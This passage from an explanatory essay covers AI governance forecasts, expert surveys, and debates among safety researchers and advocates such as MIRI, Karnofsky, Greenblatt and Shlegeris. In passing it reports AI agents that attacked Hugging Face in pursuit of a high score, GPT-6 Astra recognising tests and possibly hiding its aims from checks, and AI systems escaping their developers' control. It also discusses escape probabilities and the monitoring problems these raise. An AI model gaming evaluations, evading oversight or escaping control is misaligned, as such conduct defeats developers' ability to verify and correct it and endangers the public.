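Barnett also expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems spread, and to make them stricter as the systems improved. His main evidence was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) describes the federal approach in late November 2026 as largely voluntary. While AI became far more capable, federal rules loosened and some states tightened theirs. Besides the California and New York laws, Illinois will require annual independent audits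 from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections.

The federal government did intervene in June 2026, but it improvised. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials reportedly told CAISI, the agency that tests models, to stop publishing its evaluations, days after Trump signed an order asking companies for early access to new models. On 12 June the government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on Fable after 18 days and also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

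Barnett had worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of rules, and these events partly support his concern. A restriction based on users' nationality may keep foreign spies from getting a model, but it does little to control a model that pursues its own goals.

His most precise forecast was a 60–90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, examine its internal workings or have a second model judge whether it is lying. As of early December 2026, no federal rule required this, though eight years remain.

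Barnett reasoned that if deception proved hard to detect, evidence of the problem would accumulate and regulators would adapt. Some of that evidence came in 2026, when testers could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe. OpenAI released the model anyway, and three months later Congress had not passed a law in response. Barnett was right that AI would get a lot of attention, but so far that attention has led to binding national rules less steadily than he expected.

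In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, several readers objected that advocates had worked hard to bring about the policies of 2023. Another pointed out that China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, although few people there were worried about extinction. Governments evidently regulate AI without such advocates, but the same reader thought advocates had clearly influenced the parts of Biden's order on extreme risks.

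Barnett advised against broad public campaigning. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that society tends to regulate technologies too heavily, which makes him hesitant to push for more regulation. If regulation depended on advocates' work, and they held back because they expected it anyway, their inaction would make Barnett's optimistic forecast false.

### When expecting a race helps to cause one

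In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if the other will and to race if the other won't. Carlsmith warns that this can make predictions self-fulfilling, because a country that treats its rival's betrayal as obvious will race, and the rival will then race too.

Under the example payoffs given earlier for two countries, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that its rival will hold back too. Suppose both governments put that chance at 60%. If many articles confidently calling a race inevitable lower both estimates to 50%, both governments will race, and the prediction will come true.

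But the articles would have made no difference to governments that started at 20% or 90%. They would also make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, or if one government denied the danger and meant to race regardless. In those cases a forecast of a race can be accurate without helping to cause one.

Pessimism could also spread through people who influence governments and companies. The evidence for this varies a lot:

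- **Voters.** People who expect politicians to ignore them may not bother to demand anything. This is only an argument, and the opposite is also plausible, because people who think their government is failing may get angry. In March 2026, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and that doubt is also a demand.
- **Officials.** An official who is sure that talks will fail has little reason to draft terms or train inspectors, so nothing will be ready if an opportunity comes. History supports the second half of this, since the 1938 drug law built on proposals that already existed. There is no comparable evidence that pessimism stops officials from preparing.
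- **Company staff.** Employees who think objecting is pointless will keep quiet. They would sometimes be wrong, since objections from OpenAI's staff led Greg Brockman to drop a planned political donation. But nobody has shown how many employees stay silent because they expect to fail.
- **Company leaders.** The evidence is best here, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause over a forecast about its rivals, before the situation it feared had arisen.
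- **Foreign governments.** Leaders often mention their rivals when they explain why they won't slow down. This doesn't prove that they would slow down if they trusted those rivals, because they may simply want the wealth and power.

The effect has limits even for company leaders. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November without waiting for anyone else. According to UA.News, OpenAI's researchers still say careful companies will lose to reckless ones unless the industry agrees on common rules. They use this as a reason to ask for such rules, so the same expectation can lead people to race or to seek an agreement.

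A prediction of inaction can also become a reason not to try. An October 2026 opinion piece in Mint sets out the view that a pause could not last, even if it were feasible in principle, because the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". If enough people in both governments repeat this, each government will have more reason to believe that the other fears falling behind.

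### How common the doubt is

No good survey has asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether companies and governments will act in time. The closest evidence comes from interviews and from surveys of other experts.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly researchers at leading AI companies and universities. In 17 of the interviews (68%), a fear came up that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, with regulation trailing behind. But someone can fear a delay without expecting the response to fail, so the 68% doesn't measure how many expected failure.

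The participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies if a developer crossed them. A researcher at an AI company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules. Others thought any limit precise enough to enforce would miss much of the danger. Many of the sceptics preferred requiring companies to report their progress.

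Some participants expected governments to act forcefully. In seven interviews, people suggested that the state might stop companies from keeping the most capable models to themselves, and one person thought the FBI would raid the companies. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and 25 agreed, including 10 found through personal contacts and recommendations. This makes the interviews poor evidence of how many researchers hold each view, though they are good evidence of the reasons people give.

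Foreign policy experts are more clearly pessimistic. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports a survey of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and of partner institutes abroad. It ran from April to June 2026 and drew 362 responses, about a third of them incomplete. Respondents used a slider to predict how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, and their answers were scored from 0 (a separate framework in each major country) to 100 (common rules enforced in all of them). More than 80% of the scores were below 50, and the median was 29. Only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI.

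However, more than 70% of respondents said a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have little effect. Many of them therefore expect incoherent governance unless there is a serious accident, which is less pessimistic than expecting it whatever happens. Governance could also be incoherent but strict, if each country had tough rules that differed from its neighbours'. The sample leans heavily towards older Americans. Of those who gave details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were at least 65, and only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science.

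Participants in an earlier workshop run by the forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in 2023, were also pessimistic about a treaty between the United States and China. But according to *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, the workshop had only about 20 participants, and five or six of them answered each question.

### How well forecasters have done

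Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, and its estimates for a US–China AI treaty depend heavily on how the question is worded. Its *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers treaties that control or monitor AI development, and its *Forecasting AI Futures* gives an updated figure. Another Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only that both countries sign. A narrower one, which appeared in June 2026, covers a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can).

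| What the two countries would do | Date of forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Be party to such a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Be party to such a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |
| Sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence | June 2026 | 5% | Not asked |

A country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. The 35% also came from only 19 forecasters. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers as "the chance of a treaty" should say which treaty and when. It is too early to judge any of these forecasts.

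The few forecasts that can be checked suggest that people predicted the lack of laws better than they predicted other kinds of restraint. In early December 2025, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1% chance that the United States would pass substantive AI legislation by the end of the year. It did not, but this was easy to predict with 26 days left.

In February 2025, traders on the play-money market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 4% chance that one of these companies would announce a safety pause on all large training runs before 2026. A pause of any length would count. The deadline passed without one, but OpenAI's pause in September 2026 would probably have qualified. Someone who had assumed that 2026 would be like 2025 would have made the mistake Schubert describes.

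Experts may also have underestimated how readily the US government would act. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that asked AI experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order against Anthropic's models. That order didn't count because the models were already public, but the institute said it would check whether the action on GPT-5.6 counted.

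People who expected any restriction to come late had argued that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Both arguments assume that past behaviour will continue. The June order shows how quickly a government can change its behaviour, but not that it will choose a useful measure.

Other forecasts are still open. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, and a 10% chance that the government would have a formal veto over frontier models before 2028. Too few questions have been settled to show whether pessimists about AI are well calibrated.

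### Visibility, time and the power to act

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe or seem less urgent than other problems. Conflict may prevent cooperation, or the problem may be harder to solve than it first appeared. He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between cases and so expect too much sleepwalking where action is easy and too little where it is hard.

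His list suggests checking three things before accepting a forecast of inaction: whether people can see the danger, whether they have time to react, and whether those who see it can do anything about it. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible? | Time to react? | Can those who see it act? | Likelier error in forecasting inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K bug | Yes | Years | Yes, each owner could fix its own computers | Sleepwalk bias |
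| AI agents hacking outside companies | Yes, since July 2026 | Probably, for known methods | Yes, AI companies can improve their own security | Sleepwalk bias |
| A US–China race to superintelligence | Disputed | Perhaps a few years | Mostly only together | Self-fulfilling pessimism |
| Misalignment in a model used only inside a company | Hardly | Perhaps months | Some staff can | Neither, since the forecast may simply be right |

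The last case could become more common. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models internal once they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, voters and most officials would learn about the danger late, if at all.

A visible disaster may not come in time to serve as a warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 and, if that happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Wiblin thinks companies might fully automate AI research four years earlier, in 2027.

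## Which futures researchers choose to work on

Two researchers can both expect too little restraint from companies and governments and still have good reasons to choose opposite work. One may leave politics alone and do technical research, while the other may choose to work on politics.

### What a small improvement is worth

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if AI developers hold back and 50% if they don't, and there is a 10% chance that they will hold back. The overall risk is then

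(10% × 10%) + (90% × 50%) = 46%.

An advocate who raises the chance of restraint by 2 percentage points cuts the overall risk by 2% of the 40-point difference, which is 0.8 points. A technical researcher who lowers the risk without restraint from 50% to 49% helps in nine futures out of ten, and so cuts the overall risk by 0.9 points. Technical work is slightly better here, but other assumptions reverse the order:

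| Chance of restraint | Risk without restraint | Technical work lowers that risk by | Overall gain from advocacy | Overall gain from technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1 point | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 50% | 1 point | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1 points | 1.78 points | 0.09 points |

The people in the first and last rows are equally pessimistic about politics. The one in the last row also thinks alignment is so hard that today's research barely helps. On those assumptions, advocacy is about 20 times as valuable as technical work.

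The gain from advocacy is the same in the first two rows because adding 2 percentage points to the chance of restraint is worth the same whether that chance starts at 10% or 50%. Political pessimism counts against advocacy only if it means nobody can change the odds. If restraint is unlikely because few people have asked for it, a modest campaign could help a lot, but if powerful interests would block it anyway, even a large campaign might achieve nothing. Carlsmith notes that many people who campaign for restraint admit it is extremely unlikely. They do it because they think everything else is even less likely to work.

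All these numbers are guesses, and more discussion may not improve them much. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes a forecasting tournament in which subject experts still disagreed with superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) about the risk from AI after months of debate. A one-point change in that risk would be even harder to estimate.

### "Death with Dignity"

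Yudkowsky's view is close to the last row of the table. In "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Some readers wondered whether the post was an April Fools' joke, but a colleague at MIRI explained that only the title and the last question and answer were jokes.

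Yudkowsky advised people to keep improving humanity's odds of survival, however low, without counting on success. He proposed measuring "dignity" by the logarithm of those odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom). Anything that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
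| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 points |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 points |

This scale doesn't change which of two projects is better if their effects are known, because the odds rise whenever the chance of survival does. It mainly helps people stay motivated when that chance is tiny. If a year of hard work always earns one bit, it raises the chance of survival far more when that chance starts near 50% than when it starts near zero. Yudkowsky says he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance was around 50%.

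Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a plan will work on the grounds that everyone will die anyway if it can't. He thinks people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. After three assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real. He would rather people work on the situation as they actually see it, so that they are ready to use any good luck they didn't foresee.

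This does not rule out working on an unlikely future. Someone who gives restraint a 10% chance can still campaign for it, as long as they keep using that estimate when deciding what to do.

One reader objected that trying to "help humanity die with dignity" was emotionally the same as giving up. The MIRI colleague replied to such worries, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and that its staff did not have to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%. The sample is small, but a researcher who puts the risk at 66% has much more reason to expect ordinary work to help than one who puts it at 98%.

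MIRI has since put most of its effort into policy. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 MIRI post saying that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would first make people more intelligent, then have those people work on alignment. Yudkowsky has, however, supported some technical research into how models work internally.

### "Success without dignity"

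In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) replied that humanity had a better than 10% chance of getting lucky and avoiding takeover, even if the AI safety field stopped growing and discovered nothing surprising.

In his hopeful scenario, the first AI systems with roughly human abilities turn out to be fairly easy to align. They have learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they may already understand what a supervisor wants and need only a little more training to do it. Companies also have commercial reasons to catch bad behaviour, and could train some AI systems to look for faults in others. If the trustworthy systems greatly outnumbered the rest, they could help with alignment research, repair security flaws or produce evidence that persuades governments of the danger.

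Karnofsky lists three main objections. AI might pass human level too quickly for anyone to use human-level systems, even human-level AI might need ambitious goals of its own, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but it could still be likely that at least one is. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, that probability would be 78%. Even if any one of them being right meant certain doom, the 22% chance that all three were wrong would still be above his 10%.

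One reason for his optimism has weakened. He wrote that the best models of early 2023 had received very little training based on scoring their attempts, and guessed this would change for the worse. Companies now use such training heavily, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score.

His advice about priorities doesn't depend on that detail. He contrasts two outlooks. People with the first think only a miracle can save humanity, so they want to gain time and support brilliant researchers who might produce one. People with the second, which he shares, think many imperfect things could each help a little, including alignment research, safety standards, security and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects some researchers prefer the first because it excuses them from politics and public relations. That may be true of some, but people who enjoy politics have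 an equally convenient reason to prefer the second.

### Greenblatt's plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research plans for several levels of political will instead of choosing one future. His 2025 plans include what researchers could do at each level.

| Plan | Political will | Main work for safety researchers | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows about ten years of slower development | A very large programme of safety and security research | 7% |
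| B | The US government protects its companies' lead, which buys one to three years | Safety research, with security strong enough to protect the lead | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends much of a lead of a few months on safety | The most urgent safety work, much of it done by AI | 20% |
| D | The leading company cares little, but a few of its staff care a lot | Cheap measures that the company will tolerate | 45% |
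| E | Almost none | Mostly trying to create more political will | 75% |

By these estimates, moving from D to C cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, and moving from B to A cuts it by 6. An advocate who shifted 2% of possible futures from D to C would lower the overall risk by 0.5 points, while the same shift from B to A would lower it by 0.12. Anyone who accepts the estimates has a strong reason to persuade a leading company to take more care, even if a treaty is unattainable. MIRI's researchers would reject the estimates because they doubt that a few months of extra work would make much difference.

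The companies' behaviour in 2026 falls between plans C and D. Anthropic's six-week delay used up a noticeable part of a short lead, as in plan C. OpenAI also paused, but then released GPT-6 Astra even though testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks too much planning assumes a responsible company with a large lead, and *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) calls for more work on worse situations. People avoid discussing these situations for understandable reasons. Employees would make their company look reckless by admitting how little delay it would accept, and outsiders worry that if they discuss measures that are easy to adopt, companies will treat those as good enough.

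Under the more demanding approach, a company must make a "safety case", a detailed argument that a system is safe, before using it. Shlegeris suggests this could mean showing that the company's AI systems have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than a 5% chance even if they try hard to get around the safeguards.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* gives two reasons to doubt that companies could soon make such cases for systems better than top human experts. Companies would need security that could stop the most capable states, and they would have to show that the AI was not secretly working against them. The paper predicts that no company will have such security within four years, especially not without crippling its own productivity. If so, researchers who prepare only for companies with strong safety cases may be preparing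 for a situation that won't occur.

### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris imagines ten employees who take misalignment seriously at a company that mostly just talks about it. They might get 3% of its computing power. They have little influence, and if a safety measure makes other people's work harder, the company will drop it. Their methods therefore have to be simple and undemanding for everyone else, though the team can do complicated work itself.

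The ten could make it harder for the company's AI to escape, gather evidence of danger that might persuade their managers to do more, and try to produce an AI trustworthy enough to take over some of the safety work. Outside researchers could help by developing methods the ten can adopt. If the careless company is far ahead, Shlegeris thinks more responsible companies should perhaps concentrate on research it could use, even if they then do less to make their own models safer. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave public research to people elsewhere.

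Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes this situation from one where a company shares the researchers' fears but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. Both companies will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. But the worried company will probably try to get the most safety for the usefulness it gives up, while researchers at the careless one first have to win support for each measure.

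Readers of Shlegeris's post doubted that the ten could do much. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost everything useful affects other people's work. He also said that ten ordinary safety researchers might get 0.3% of the computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, though he thought they could still do useful work with it. Others pointed out that a company might restrict its most dangerous project to a small trusted group, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

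Events at OpenAI in 2026 support both sides. METR and Redwood reviewed the company's systems, which was the kind of outside help Shlegeris had in mind. But the team that noticed agents misbehaving in May didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. People inside a company who notice a problem can help only if the right colleagues understand the warning and act on it.

### Using a short lead well

Some people join a leading company because they hope it will stay ahead and then slow down when the danger is greatest. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A cautious company can do it without anyone else's agreement, but it can't gain more time than the length of its lead, which at present is a few months at most. If all the companies race to build a lead they can later use for safety, they might all end up with little or none.

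Many people who expect little restraint want AI to do alignment research, because automating the research could make a short delay valuable. Carlsmith describes human alignment researchers as extremely scarce and slow. For illustration, if AI made the research ten times faster, a company that used a three-month lead for it could do work that would otherwise take 30 months.

Using AI for safety research has two obvious problems. The same AI could speed up work on more dangerous models, and researchers would have to trust AI to help decide whether AI can be trusted. Karnofsky partly answers the first by arguing that safety research would not have to keep up indefinitely, because a convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to act, and a cheap solution that worked for stronger models might spread quickly.

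In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described an approach to the second problem in which they examine a model several times during training, using many different methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for a rough explanation, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks too hard.

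This approach suits a company in a hurry because it doesn't require a complete theory of alignment, but it depends on checks that can catch a model hiding its aims. A model that recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra often did, could pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. If researchers also discard each version that fails, they may end up with the version that is best at passing the checks.

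### Whether safety work gives companies cover

People who want AI development to stop can object that all this helps companies to keep racing. A company can point to its safety team when critics tell it to stop, and researchers who depend on its goodwill may criticise it less. Planning for bad situations can also make terrible risks seem normal. For example, plan C carries a one-in-five chance of an AI takeover, but it looks good next to plans D and E.

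The usual defense of doing safety work at a careless AI company is that if its safety researchers left, the company probably wouldn't slow down and would have fewer people to prevent a disaster. Those who stay can also collect evidence that outsiders could never get, though one reader of *Ten people on the inside* warned that the company might stop them from publishing it.

In this section's first example, technical work cuts the overall risk from 46% to 45.1%. If the work also makes restraint less likely by providing cover, the benefit disappears once the chance of restraint falls from 10% to about 7.7%. Nobody has measured whether safety teams have an effect that large, or whether they make restraint less likely at all. They might make it more likely if they find something alarming and the company lets them say so.

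Whether to leave probably also depends on the company. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more person adds less. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Wiblin credits with building support in Congress, is consistent with this. The same resignation from a company with only ten safety staff might have done more harm than good.

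### Carlsmith's defence of technical work

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants serious effort on restraint. He doesn't think it should be the only thing people worried about AI work on. He thinks technical work could improve humanity's chances whether or not anyone slows down. In his view, abandoning that work would make sense only for someone very confident that humanity needs a ban lasting decades, and nobody should be that confident.

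Uncertainty alone doesn't make technical work the better choice. Someone who thinks the first and last rows of the first table are equally likely would expect an average of 1.29 points from advocacy and about 0.5 from technical work, so they should prefer advocacy at first. But a field with many people would probably run out of the best advocacy opportunities and then gain more by moving some people to technical work.

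A better argument for doing both is that restraint achieves much less without technical research. Restraint lowers the risk to 10% only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose that without this research the risk would fall only from 50% to 40%. Adding 2 points to the chance of restraint would then reduce the overall risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.8, so the advocate's work is four times as valuable if researchers are ready to use the time.

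Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time differently, by making people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop a method and create the enhanced people, who would then need time to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer could eventually be faster, because the copies could run at high speed. But he thinks the technology is quite far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

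People who disagree about what a pause is for will also disagree about how long it has to be. Carlsmith thinks a pause of a few years is much more realistic than one lasting decades, which is a good reason to prepare automated alignment research. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such research can't work, a pause of a few years would mostly postpone the disaster, and only a much longer one would help.

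*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends preparing for several futures, because a plan that depends on many conditions fails if any one of them is false. If a plan needs five independent things to go right and each has an 80% chance, it has only a 33% chance of working. The paper praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that examines four possible futures and how each could end well. Barnett and Scher prefer to build the ability to halt AI development and then use it, which, on this account, depends on the fewest conditions. But the number of conditions doesn't settle the choice, because the likelihood of each one also matters. If a halt needs only political will, but the chance of getting it is 10%, a halt is still less likely to happen than the plan with five conditions is to work.

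## What advocates ask for when they expect refusal

People who campaign for restraint have to decide how much to ask for. They may get nothing if they ask for a worldwide halt, but a law that Congress might pass next year, such as one requiring incident reports, may do little to reduce the danger they fear.

### Why MIRI asks for a shutdown

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It started a new programme of technical research in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Soares was writing that it had "largely failed".

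In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its staff had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and in 2023 the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the staff had expected. At a Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone present to estimate the chance of doomsday. MIRI still thought a political campaign was very unlikely to work, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

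Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote. She expected more from research that would help regulators write safety standards, and from persuading decision-makers inside AI companies, than from hoping for strong regulation within one to three years.

A second document, published that May, explains what MIRI wants and why it won't start from a compromise. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and thinks nothing less will prevent extinction. It expects most bills on the subject to end up ineffective because legislators trade concessions. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI doesn't think a milder message would make them understand this.

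MIRI also thinks plenty of other groups already do the patient work of building coalitions. It says many people at those groups agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, and that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions. It accepts that it may get fewer invitations because it is blunt.

MIRI's demand for a halt is different from a bargaining tactic. Someone who demands a halt to get compulsory audits has succeeded if the audits become law, but MIRI would still expect everyone to die. Its one smaller request is that governments and companies prepare the means to stop AI development in case they later decide to.

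### The book, the statement and the protests

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. In it, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They call for an international ban strict enough that nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

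A month later the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, a much less detailed request that drew far more signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* calls this an escalation from the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people had signed by the time Mindplex published *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which dismisses the ban as futile and possibly dangerous. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

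MIRI doesn't organize protests, though some of its staff attend them. The best-known protest group is PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants a treaty and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, but it also campaigns on narrower issues. In 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed its open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model.

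So far these protests have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames this on demands too hedged to excite anyone, such as asking chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does. That demand is hard to reduce to a slogan, though it makes sense in a stag hunt, where each player benefits from cooperating only if the others cooperate too.

### Whether the Overton window moved

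The Overton window is the range of proposals that a politician can support without looking extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He thought that politicians mostly stay inside the window and that outsiders have to move it. MIRI wrote in 2024 that it wanted to shatter the window.

The best evidence of movement is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. An open letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, and eleven months later the prohibition was a bill in both chambers of Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bill's public supporters included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes leading progressives as taking a firm stand.

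In Britain, ControlAI took a more direct approach by emailing politicians to ask for meetings. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. These are the campaign's own figures, lawmakers risk little by adding their names, and no government bill had followed by September 2026. But the campaign shows that talking about extinction doesn't automatically end the conversation, as some of the group's advisers had feared it would.

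It is harder to show that the campaigns caused the change in Washington. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office justified the ban by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the office cited a Meta model that reached the internet because of a badly configured test and hacked another company. By then, the heads of the AI companies were also issuing warnings. The public didn't need much persuading either, since most American voters already wanted to slow AI down in 2023.

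Most likely, the incidents created the urgency and the campaigns supplied the idea of what to demand. Without the book and the statement, Sanders might well still have proposed something drastic in September 2026, but it might have been about jobs or data centres instead of superintelligence.

Even this bill is a compromise by MIRI's standards. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so the pause would not cover DeepSeek-R1, which the treaty would have banned.

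### What smaller demands have achieved

Most AI policy groups ask for transparency, audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These demands have produced nearly all the binding American rules on frontier AI, though all of those are state laws. California's has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether it has prevented anything. Compromise also weakened the law. Its basic duty to report a loss of control over a model applies only when someone dies or is hurt, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers.

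Pressure has also worked without a law. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. The company released former staff from those agreements within weeks. Outside audits have advanced similarly, with Anthropic and OpenAI both promising to let evaluators work inside their companies.

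Congress has plenty of modest bills to choose from. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes several:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers of the most powerful systems able to shut them down, and let three federal officials step in if a system is causing harm |
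| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (Republican), Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Have the federal standards agency write standards for tracking AI agents, identifying who built them and revoking their access |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Make developers install a way for humans to shut systems down in an emergency |

None of these proposals has become law. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September, although he belongs to the majority party and was asking for little more than a way to shut AI systems down. Bill Gates thinks a shutdown requirement addresses the wrong problem, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He would prefer mandatory monitoring.

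*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* draws a broader lesson from SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. People had argued that a pause was politically impossible and that advocates should settle for nudges. SB 1047 was a nudge that mostly spelled out what taking reasonable care would mean for the largest models, and Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. The milder SB 53 became law a year later. So a modest demand can still fail, though advocates can return with a milder version.

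### Leicht's critique of international schemes

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, thinks much of the best work in the field goes into treaties that no government has a reason to sign. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he says advocates treat the problem as a coordination puzzle, as if a clever enough design would satisfy everybody. He thinks the obstacles are political, and he names three.

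The governments that matter don't want a treaty. The United States could mostly change how companies build AI through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Verifying a treaty would mean showing a rival some of its most closely guarded technology. Smaller countries care less and know less, and when they propose limits, the leading countries suspect them of trying to catch up.

Governments also disagree about how important AI is. When the United States divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected India to contest its place in the second tier and the European Union to protest that its members had been placed in different tiers. He saw little of either, and concluded that most foreign ministries had no idea what was at stake.

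Finally, opinions about AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about products. When AI became a major political subject, national leaders reopened compromises that junior officials had spent years reaching, and the law nearly collapsed. Leicht expects the same to happen to any treaty whose negotiators start with deepfakes and move on to military power.

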